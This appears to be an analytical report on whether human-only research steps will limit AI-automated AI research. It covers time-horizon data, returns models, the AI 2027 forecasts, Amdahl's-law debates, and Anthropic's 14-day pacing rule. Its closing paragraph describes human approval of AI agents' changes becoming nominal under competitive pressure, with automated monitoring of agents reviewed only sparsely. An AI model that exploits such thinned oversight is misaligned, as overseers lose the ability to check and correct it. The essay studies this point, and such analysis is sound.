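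In the long run, the smaller of the two numbers determines how the speed of progress changes. With each doubling of cumulative research, progress becomes twice as fast if that number is 2, about 5% faster if it is 1.07, and 13% slower if it is 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. In Tadepalli's model the same condition produces both, although a real laboratory would run into some other limit long before infinity.

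### From task lengths to the human-only share

Nobody has published a list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic's index comes closest, but the company released only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths, both of which he can observe, to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking.

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works,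 since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can be one long task if each fix reveals a new problem.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Tadepalli uses a later estimate that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

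He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of all working hours that belong to tasks longer than the horizon. Above four hours, he assumes that this fraction follows a Pareto distribution, a curve that falls by the same proportion with every doubling of length:

Human-only share = *F*₀ × (*h*/*h*₀)^(−*k*)

The horizon is *h*, its starting length *h*₀ is four hours, and *F*₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than *h*₀. The exponent *k* is higher when very long tasks are rarer. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from METR's tasks, so each doubling of the horizon leaves people with 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the work they had.

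Suppose all the remaining human work is in tasks longer than four hours. When the horizon doubles from four hours to eight, the human share falls from 100% to 40%. At 16 hours it is 40% of 40%, or 16%, and at 32 hours it is 6.6%. The table gives the ceilings for these shares. Its last column shows what a laboratory would produce at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's starting value, if its AI workforce stayed at ten times its human staff.

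| Horizon | Human-only share | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Output with ten AI workers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 2.5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 16 hours | 16% | 6.1 | 105 | 10.5 |
| 32 hours | 6.6% | 15 | 1,080 | 11 |

The second doubling automates only 24 percentage points of the work and the third only 10, but each raises the ceiling by the same factor as the first. Output levels off at 11, the combined effort of one person and ten AI workers, because the limit is then the number of AI workers rather than the work left to people.

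At one doubling every 131 days, three doublings take 13 months. But some of the past growth in horizons came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, and at that rate three doublings on fixed hardware would take about 28 months.

### What the historical data imply

Tadepalli converts these speeds into returns by comparing them with the growth of research effort, which he measures by staff numbers at leading laboratories. He expresses yearly growth in natural logarithms, so the staff growth rate of 0.86 means that staff numbers multiplied by about 2.4 (*e*^0.86) each year.

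To find how fast the human-only share shrinks, he multiplies *k* by the growth rate of horizons and by software's part in that growth. The product, 1.31 × 1.93 × 0.46, is about 1.16, so the share would fall each year to 31% of its size the year before. The capability returns are about 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or 3.45. AI's efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. A doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold but makes the AI workforce only 2.1 times as large, barely more than the next doubling requires.

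The low value of σ makes fixed ceilings very restrictive, but it matters much less here. Even at σ = 0, where no task can replace another, the capability returns would be 1.35, and the human share would still shrink fast enough.

Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
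|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in another 7%. So in this model, insufficient growth of the AI workforce is a much more likely obstacle than the tasks left to people.

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet the condition under the ranges Tadepalli chose, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Other defensible ranges would change it. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and gives half the weight to the highest because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI. With equal weights, the central estimate of efficiency returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07. Only about 42% of simulations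 would then meet the efficiency condition, so the share meeting both conditions could be no higher. He also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure instead of staff growth at the leading laboratories would put the efficiency returns above 4.

The simulations also assume that the model is correct. The model uses computing power only to run AI workers, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the acceleration even if both returns were above 1. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, so both could hold even if AI's contribution is currently about 60% as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

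### A faster trend in 2026

Horizons have since grown faster, doubling about every 3.6 months according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On the old tasks, the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

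With the faster trend, the capability returns rise from 3.45 to about 4.1. The efficiency returns stay at 1.07, and because the smaller number determines the pace, the forecast hardly changes. Even an arbitrarily fast trend would raise the share of simulations meeting both conditions only from 49% to 56%, by adding the 7% in which only the capability condition failed.

The faster trend may not mean higher returns. Tadepalli uses staff growth to represent all research effort because AI contributed little during most of the period he studied, but that is no longer safe to assume. If AI doubled what the staff produced over the past year, research effort grew at a rate of about 1.55 instead of 0.86, and the capability returns would be 2.3 instead of 4.1. Efficiency would have had to grow more than 4.7-fold in the year to keep the efficiency returns above 1.

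If the trend continues, a 27-hour horizon will grow to three months of full-time work by early 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that give a similar date, with AI automating research projects of that kind by mid-2028. But both dates are based on benchmark tasks, and the human-only share depends on real tasks.

### Whether longer tasks are harder tasks

Taken literally, Tadepalli's formula gives a human-only share of about 6% at a horizon of 27 hours. Even if everything Claude led at Anthropic in August counts as automated, people were essential for 74% of the work. OpenAI found that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on real work was probably below four hours.

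Part of the gap comes from the way METR has to build its tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all the tasks, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. METR itself compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

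Tadepalli uses only the growth of horizons, not their level, so this damages his argument less than it appears to. If real research tasks are as hard as benchmark tasks ten times as long, the human share will be larger at any given time, but it will shrink at the same rate. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels.

Anthropic's index allows a rough check of the rate. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74%, so AI took over about a quarter of the remaining work. If *k* were 1.31 and horizons doubled every 131 days, it would have taken over more than 70%. If the slower rate continued and software again accounted for 46% of it, the capability returns would be about 0.8, and the human share would shrink too slowly. Six months at one company can't establish a long-run rate, especially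 as automation may speed up after a slow start. But the index records actual work, and the returns it implies are far below 3.45.

Task length also doesn't account for the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation, but OpenAI concludes that the kind of work also matters.

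### Judgement that takes ten minutes

The learning-rate researcher might need only ten minutes to choose one oddity out of a dozen in the training records. People still make most such choices, and agents given six days to work on a research question have failed at them. If task length alone determined what AI could do, AI would have taken over this decision long before it could write her training code.

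METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a trend measured on checkable tasks may not apply to those tasks, because research taste is harder to train than coding. Epoch AI likewise warns that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

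Suppose 5% of research work is judgement that stays human while the rest follows Tadepalli's trend. After three doublings of the horizon, the human-only share is 11%, compared with 6.6% if all the work followed the trend. The share then levels off at 5%, so the capability returns eventually fall to zero and the acceleration ends. By then, research could be up to 20 times faster at σ = 0 and up to about 2,200 times faster at σ = 0.61.

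If the 5% also shrinks, but more slowly than the rest, it will eventually make up most of the remaining work, and the overall pace will depend mainly on how fast it shrinks. An average over many coding tasks and a few judgement tasks would overstate that rate. However, Tadepalli's model may understate what AI could gain from better judgement. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would only be more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

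### Tasks longer than anyone has timed

The finding that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work comes from 15 tasks, the only ones in Tadepalli's sample that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so his data no longer cover the horizons of the best models. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in that set but measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

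The result also depends on where the fit begins. In the sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working time and tasks longer than eight hours for 37%. The first doubling therefore removes half of the remaining work rather than 60%. Fitting the curve from one hour upwards gives *k* = 0.52, which means each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers give *k* = 1.87, or 73% per doubling, but those developers were asked for tasks of no more than two hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are.

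At σ = 0.61, the capability returns are about 1.4 even with the lowest of these values. They drop below 1 if σ is also low, for example to 0.54 with *k* = 0.52 and σ = 0.

More tasks of the same sort would not fully settle the value of *k*, because METR's designers chose how many long tasks to include. Real laboratories may have far more of their work in projects that last months. A manager can sometimes divide such a project into tasks short enough for AI, but dividing it well requires understanding the whole project, and people may still have to do that.

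### Success half the time

An agent that succeeds at a task half the time has not automated it in the ordinary sense. If a task takes a person four hours and AI attempts it first, she might spend 24 minutes checking the result and half the time have to do the task herself. On average she spends 2.4 hours, a saving of 40%. She would save more if she could predict which tasks AI would fail, and to some extent she can. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon length, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

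Tadepalli replies that the choice of a 50% success rate changes how long the horizon is but not how fast it grows, since METR originally found the same doubling times for 50% and 80% success. He also cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each hour the task would take a human. In this model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%, and all three would double together.

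Real work may not follow this pattern. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's published figures also suggest this. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives the following horizons.

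| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If people can hand a task to AI only when it is reliable at it, the 80% horizon matters more, and at its growth rate the capability returns would again be about 0.8.

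However, the calculation is fragile because it estimates success on tasks that take a few minutes from figures for tasks that take several hours. If success on the longer tasks had reached 33% in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would have almost doubled, and the returns would be about 2. OpenAI could replace this guess with a measurement by publishing success rates for shorter tasks.

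### When hardware and spending also grow

Tadepalli keeps the number of chips fixed to see what software could do alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model how the rest of the economy responds. In their model, advances in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

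That simulation starts after the human steps in software research have already disappeared, so it can't show how quickly they will disappear. But Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on capability is a similar requirement.

More hardware would help with both of his conditions. Additional chips can run more AI workers even if efficiency does not improve, which eases the tighter of the two limits. They also allow larger training runs. He estimates that these account for about 54% of the growth in time horizons, so the human-only share would shrink roughly twice as fast as on fixed hardware.

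It is still unknown whether the human share of real tasks is shrinking fast enough. Anthropic could answer much of this question by rating the same list of tasks every few months, weighting each task by the time it would take without AI, and publishing how much of the work still needs a person.

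## The case that human steps will hold progress back, premise by premise

The case that human steps will hold progress back needs four premises:

1. Some essential step of research will resist automation for years.
2. Other work cannot stand in for it.
3. People cannot do it much faster or in much greater amount.
4. Nobody will drop it.

If all four premises hold for the same step, that step limits research however good AI becomes at the rest. If one fails, the limit rises or disappears. The premises are not independent, because a step that takes rare judgement is probably hard to automate, hard to replace and hard to speed up. Someone who thought each premise 70% likely should therefore give the whole argument a better chance than the 24% they would get by multiplying the four probabilities.

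### The AI 2027 scenario

Much of the debate has been about AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning in *Takeoff Forecast*. They start from AI automating coding in March 2027 and forecast three further milestones, assuming no growth in the computing power for training.

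| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Progress multiplier | Median date | Years people would need to reach the next milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 | 95 |
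| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | April 2028 | – |

The dates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the last one runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The first three kinds of system must also be fast and cheap enough to run 30 copies for each human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the best person. "Vastly better" means that if the best researcher is 4 times as good as the median one, a superintelligent AI researcher is 4 × 4 = 16 times as good as the best.

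Human steps matter most at the first milestone. A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments, while leading scientists still choose most of them and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster. Amdahl's formula would give that result if coding made up 81% of the work, but they do not reason from shares of time. They estimate how much better a company could use its chips if code cost almost nothing:

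- It could give all its chips to the most valuable project, because the chips would no longer sit idle while that team wrote code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
- It could run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

After a small deduction because identical agents share blind spots, the product is 5.8, and they settle on 5. They call this a guess and acknowledge that the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected. This is a real gap in the estimate, because someone has to choose and interpret the experiments when research moves five times as fast.

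The multiplier of 25 has a different basis, because a superhuman AI researcher leaves no steps for humans. Staff who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut the 30-fold speed-up to 22% of its value, or about 7. They multiply by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then reduce the result for lost diversity and arrive at 26. Another method gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The multipliers therefore depend heavily on intuition, as they say themselves.

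### A bet against Amdahl's law

The blogger Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that AI could reach such multipliers only by speeding up nearly every detail of research. If research needs its steps in fixed proportions, it can become 25 times faster only if the steps that humans alone can do took up at most 4% of the original working time. For research to become 2,000 times faster, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

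Newman gives an example of research with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but provides little or no help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones already account for this. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it beats people at whatever task would otherwise hold research up, so its weakest skill determines when it reaches the milestone. It must also work 30 times as fast as people. If AI were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit would be 3,000 instead of 100.

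In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection, but added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. The bottleneck therefore still affects the forecast's dates, but not its multipliers. If one human step cannot be automated for ten years, the superhuman AI researcher arrives ten years late, and until then the company has a multiplier closer to 5.

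### How long the last steps resist

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research judgement is hard to automate. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already have it. They see a 55% chance that this judgement will require new training exercises, which people working without AI would take about two to five years to get right. They give the remaining 30% to a need for new scientific methods, which would take about five years. Their overall estimate of four years falls to less than four months because they assume AI speeds up this work as much as any other, by 5 times at first and 25 times at the end.

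But fast coders may help less with automating judgement than with automating other skills. At a constant 5 times the normal speed, four years of work would take about ten months. If superhuman coders made work on this problem only 1.5 times faster, it would take two years and eight months. It takes a long time to find out whether a new research idea is good, and faster coding does not shorten all of that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest avoiding this wait by training a model that has seen nothing from the past six months to predict which research from those months turned out well.

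Lifland has another reason to expect AI to develop judgement soon after coding skill. Coding projects that last months have vague goals and few quick tests along the way, so an AI system that can complete one must already have learned something like judgement. Newman doubts that AI skills will advance so evenly, because work outside the usual cycle of experiments may need specialists. Examples include building tests, collecting data and designing training exercises for fields like health care. OpenAI's uneven success rates on different kinds of research task fit Newman's view better, although all of those tasks were technical.

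The AI researcher Nathan Lambert supports the premise from experience. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he describes research as poking around in data, building intuitions and starting large runs on little more than a feeling. His team once found that a small set of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, which they made without a score to guide them. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher would by definition have to do this messy work as well. He conceded part of the point, since he expected a multiplier of about 3 from superhuman coders instead of 5.

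Lambert predicted that AI would make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, and that people and AI would work together. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast counts against the first prediction. The second has held up well, as Anthropic's staff say that AI still mainly assists them.

### The authors' later forecasts

According to *Comments on AI 2027*, each of the scenario's authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive, though Kokotajlo's median was later, in early 2028.

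In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved closer to its critics. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, in significant part because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports Kokotajlo's own forecast as "around 2030". In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

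The forecasts then became shorter again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up coding inside AI companies.

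The largest change came after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario if AI alone has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

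This revision is weak evidence about the hardest human steps. It relies more on METR's very uncertain estimate than on any other source. Several of the group's methods also extend recent trends in a straight line or a smooth curve. One of them extrapolates the levels of automation at Anthropic and gives a date of late 2027. That method works only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies, and people who believe in a lasting bottleneck deny this.

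### The slow corporation

Newman still found the very high multipliers hard to believe. A reader of his second post asked him to imagine an AI company with the usual computing power but only 300 employees, who think 100 times more slowly than normal and are no better than the median American engineer in the field. The reader argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and asked why far more, better and faster staff would not then produce a large speed-up.

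A later version of the thought experiment compares three companies. The first has people who think 50 times more slowly than usual, so they get about a week's worth of thought in a year. The third has AI staff who think 50 times faster than usual, so they get 50 years' worth. Each company uses a total of 10 million chip-years of computing.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
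| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at leading companies | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Suppose the normal company needs at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. Going from slow to normal staff then makes research at least ten times faster. If going from normal to automated staff speeds research up by about as much, automation also makes it at least ten times faster. The proponents' best guess is 20 times.

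However, adding labour can speed research up by less than cutting it slows research down. Suppose labour and computing have equal weight and output is their harmonic mean, which is the case of σ = 0.5. Cutting labour to a tenth then makes research 5.5 times slower, while raising it tenfold makes research only 1.8 times faster. If σ were 1, each change would alter the speed by a factor of 3.2. A person can therefore believe both that the slow company would be severely held back and that the automated one would gain little.

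The slow company might also fail because nobody has developed ways of working that suit its ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. A training run that normally takes three months would not fit into its week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have learned to split runs across more chips and automate the search for good settings, so it would do better than the comparison suggests.

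Defenders of the argument reply that there is no reason for the gains to run out at the level of today's staff. Beings who think 50 times more slowly than people could run the same thought experiment, and their automated company would look much like a normal human one. This is a fair reason to doubt that returns collapse exactly at human speed, but it doesn't show that they continue at the same rate. Companies choose how many people and chips to have, so they are already near a point where neither is very scarce.

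The thought experiment also removes every human step at once, so it counts against the view that more research labour would hardly matter, but not against the view that one step will stay human. If slow thinking would severely hold back a company, one essential step at human speed could severely hold back a company where everything else runs 50 times faster.

### Many cheap attempts in place of judgement

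Even if AI cannot automate a step, a laboratory may need less of it. In a passage that Newman quotes, the AI 2027 forecast describes a hypothetical AI that chooses experiments superbly but cannot speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, but better choices could more than double progress because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

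Newman answers that AI will probably acquire the skills in the opposite order, since it is already good at carrying out experiments and choosing them is the more advanced skill. A laboratory therefore needs a way to use its capacity to run many experiments to choose them well. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this to some extent, since one of their estimates includes a gain of 2 to 8 times from improving research taste through quantity.

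How well an agent can make up for worse ideas by running more trials depends on the price of a trial. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas succeeds but only one in 50 of an agent's. If a trial costs $10, the agent finds a success for $500, which is probably less than the researcher's salary for the time she would need. If a trial costs $100,000, the agent spends $5 million on trials per success and the researcher spends $500,000. Karpathy's agent ran cheap trials, but decisions about a company's largest training runs are far outside that price range.

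Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. If a test wrongly passes 2% of useless ideas, an agent that tries 1,000 ideas to find 20 good ones will also pass about 20 bad ones. The researcher, who finds 20 good ideas among 100, would pass only one or two bad ones. Repeating the test removes most errors due to chance, but it doesn't catch ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones. For those, somebody still has to judge which results to trust, or the company has to pay for larger trials. So the premise that nothing can replace judgement is false where trials are cheap and their results carry over to large models, but it remains strong elsewhere.

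### Getting more from the same people

A company can't hire people who read and think ten times as fast, but it can hire more researchers and change who does the human steps and how much time they spend on them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each spend a tenth of their time choosing experiments, and AI takes over the rest of their work. The ten who choose best could make as many choices as all 100 did before by choosing full time. Alternatively, all 100 could choose full time and make ten times as many choices.

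For the survey that Forethought cites, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight researchers, friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents expected a roughly sixfold gain from having only the best people instead of median ones, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. The gain over today's staff would be smaller, because they already include some of the best people.

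The laboratory can't get the full gain in both the number and the quality of its choices. To make ten times as many, it has to leave most of them to its weaker judges, while relying on the ten best judges improves the choices without increasing their number. Either way, the gain in the value of the work can exceed the ceiling that Amdahl's formula gives. But the gain from picking the best people comes only once, whereas a faster AI would keep adding to the decisions they have to make.

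AI can also prepare decisions for people. The learning-rate researcher picks one oddity out of a dozen on a hunch. Agents could run a small test of each one overnight, and she could use the results to choose in the morning. She would still spend ten minutes choosing, but if half of her projects succeeded instead of a quarter, she would get twice as many successes for the same time spent on choices.

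With 300 oddities, she would probably ask AI to pick the three most promising, which would leave most of the judgement to the AI. If its judgement is good, the step was easier to automate than it seemed, but if it is poor, she may never see the best option. AI preparation therefore helps most where AI can easily gather the evidence and leave her to weigh it.

### Steps that people keep on purpose

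People also keep doing some steps that AI could do or that a company could skip. For example, a bank may require a named person to approve each change to its payment software even if automated review catches more faults than a person does.

In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have to wait for failures on real roads, and the public may not want to be test subjects. This limit applies more to products than to research inside an AI company, where the company decides which delays to accept.

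Anthropic adopted one such delay in November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. The company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first.

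The wait takes no human work, so it is a fixed-time process that people have chosen to add. It doesn't cap the speed-up as Amdahl's law does, because research continues with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results from the AI Futures Project's modelling of the effect.

| Waiting period, if it applies throughout the acceleration | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
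|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from the same forecasting model that did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

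The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if the older models did useful work during the waits.

### Whether competition would remove them

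On Lifland's figures, a developer that adopted the longer wait by itself would automate its research about two months late, so a rival less than two months behind would overtake it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic told investors safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A 14-day wait is less of a competitive disadvantage, but mainly because it delays so little. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety, so it could also loosen the rule without shortening the wait.

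Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Recruitment can probably spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk assessment, but it is less likely to sustain a rule that makes a company lose its lead.

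A rule for everyone would remove much of that disadvantage, and it has some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first call for a slower pace. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Unless both governments took part, an agreement among American companies would last only as long as those companies felt safely ahead.

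Competition can also shrink a human step without removing it. A company under pressure can keep its rule that a person must approve every change but let that person approve a hundred changes with one click. Anthropic's automated filtering of its agents' activity has a similar effect, since people still oversee the agents but review only a tiny fraction of the flagged records.
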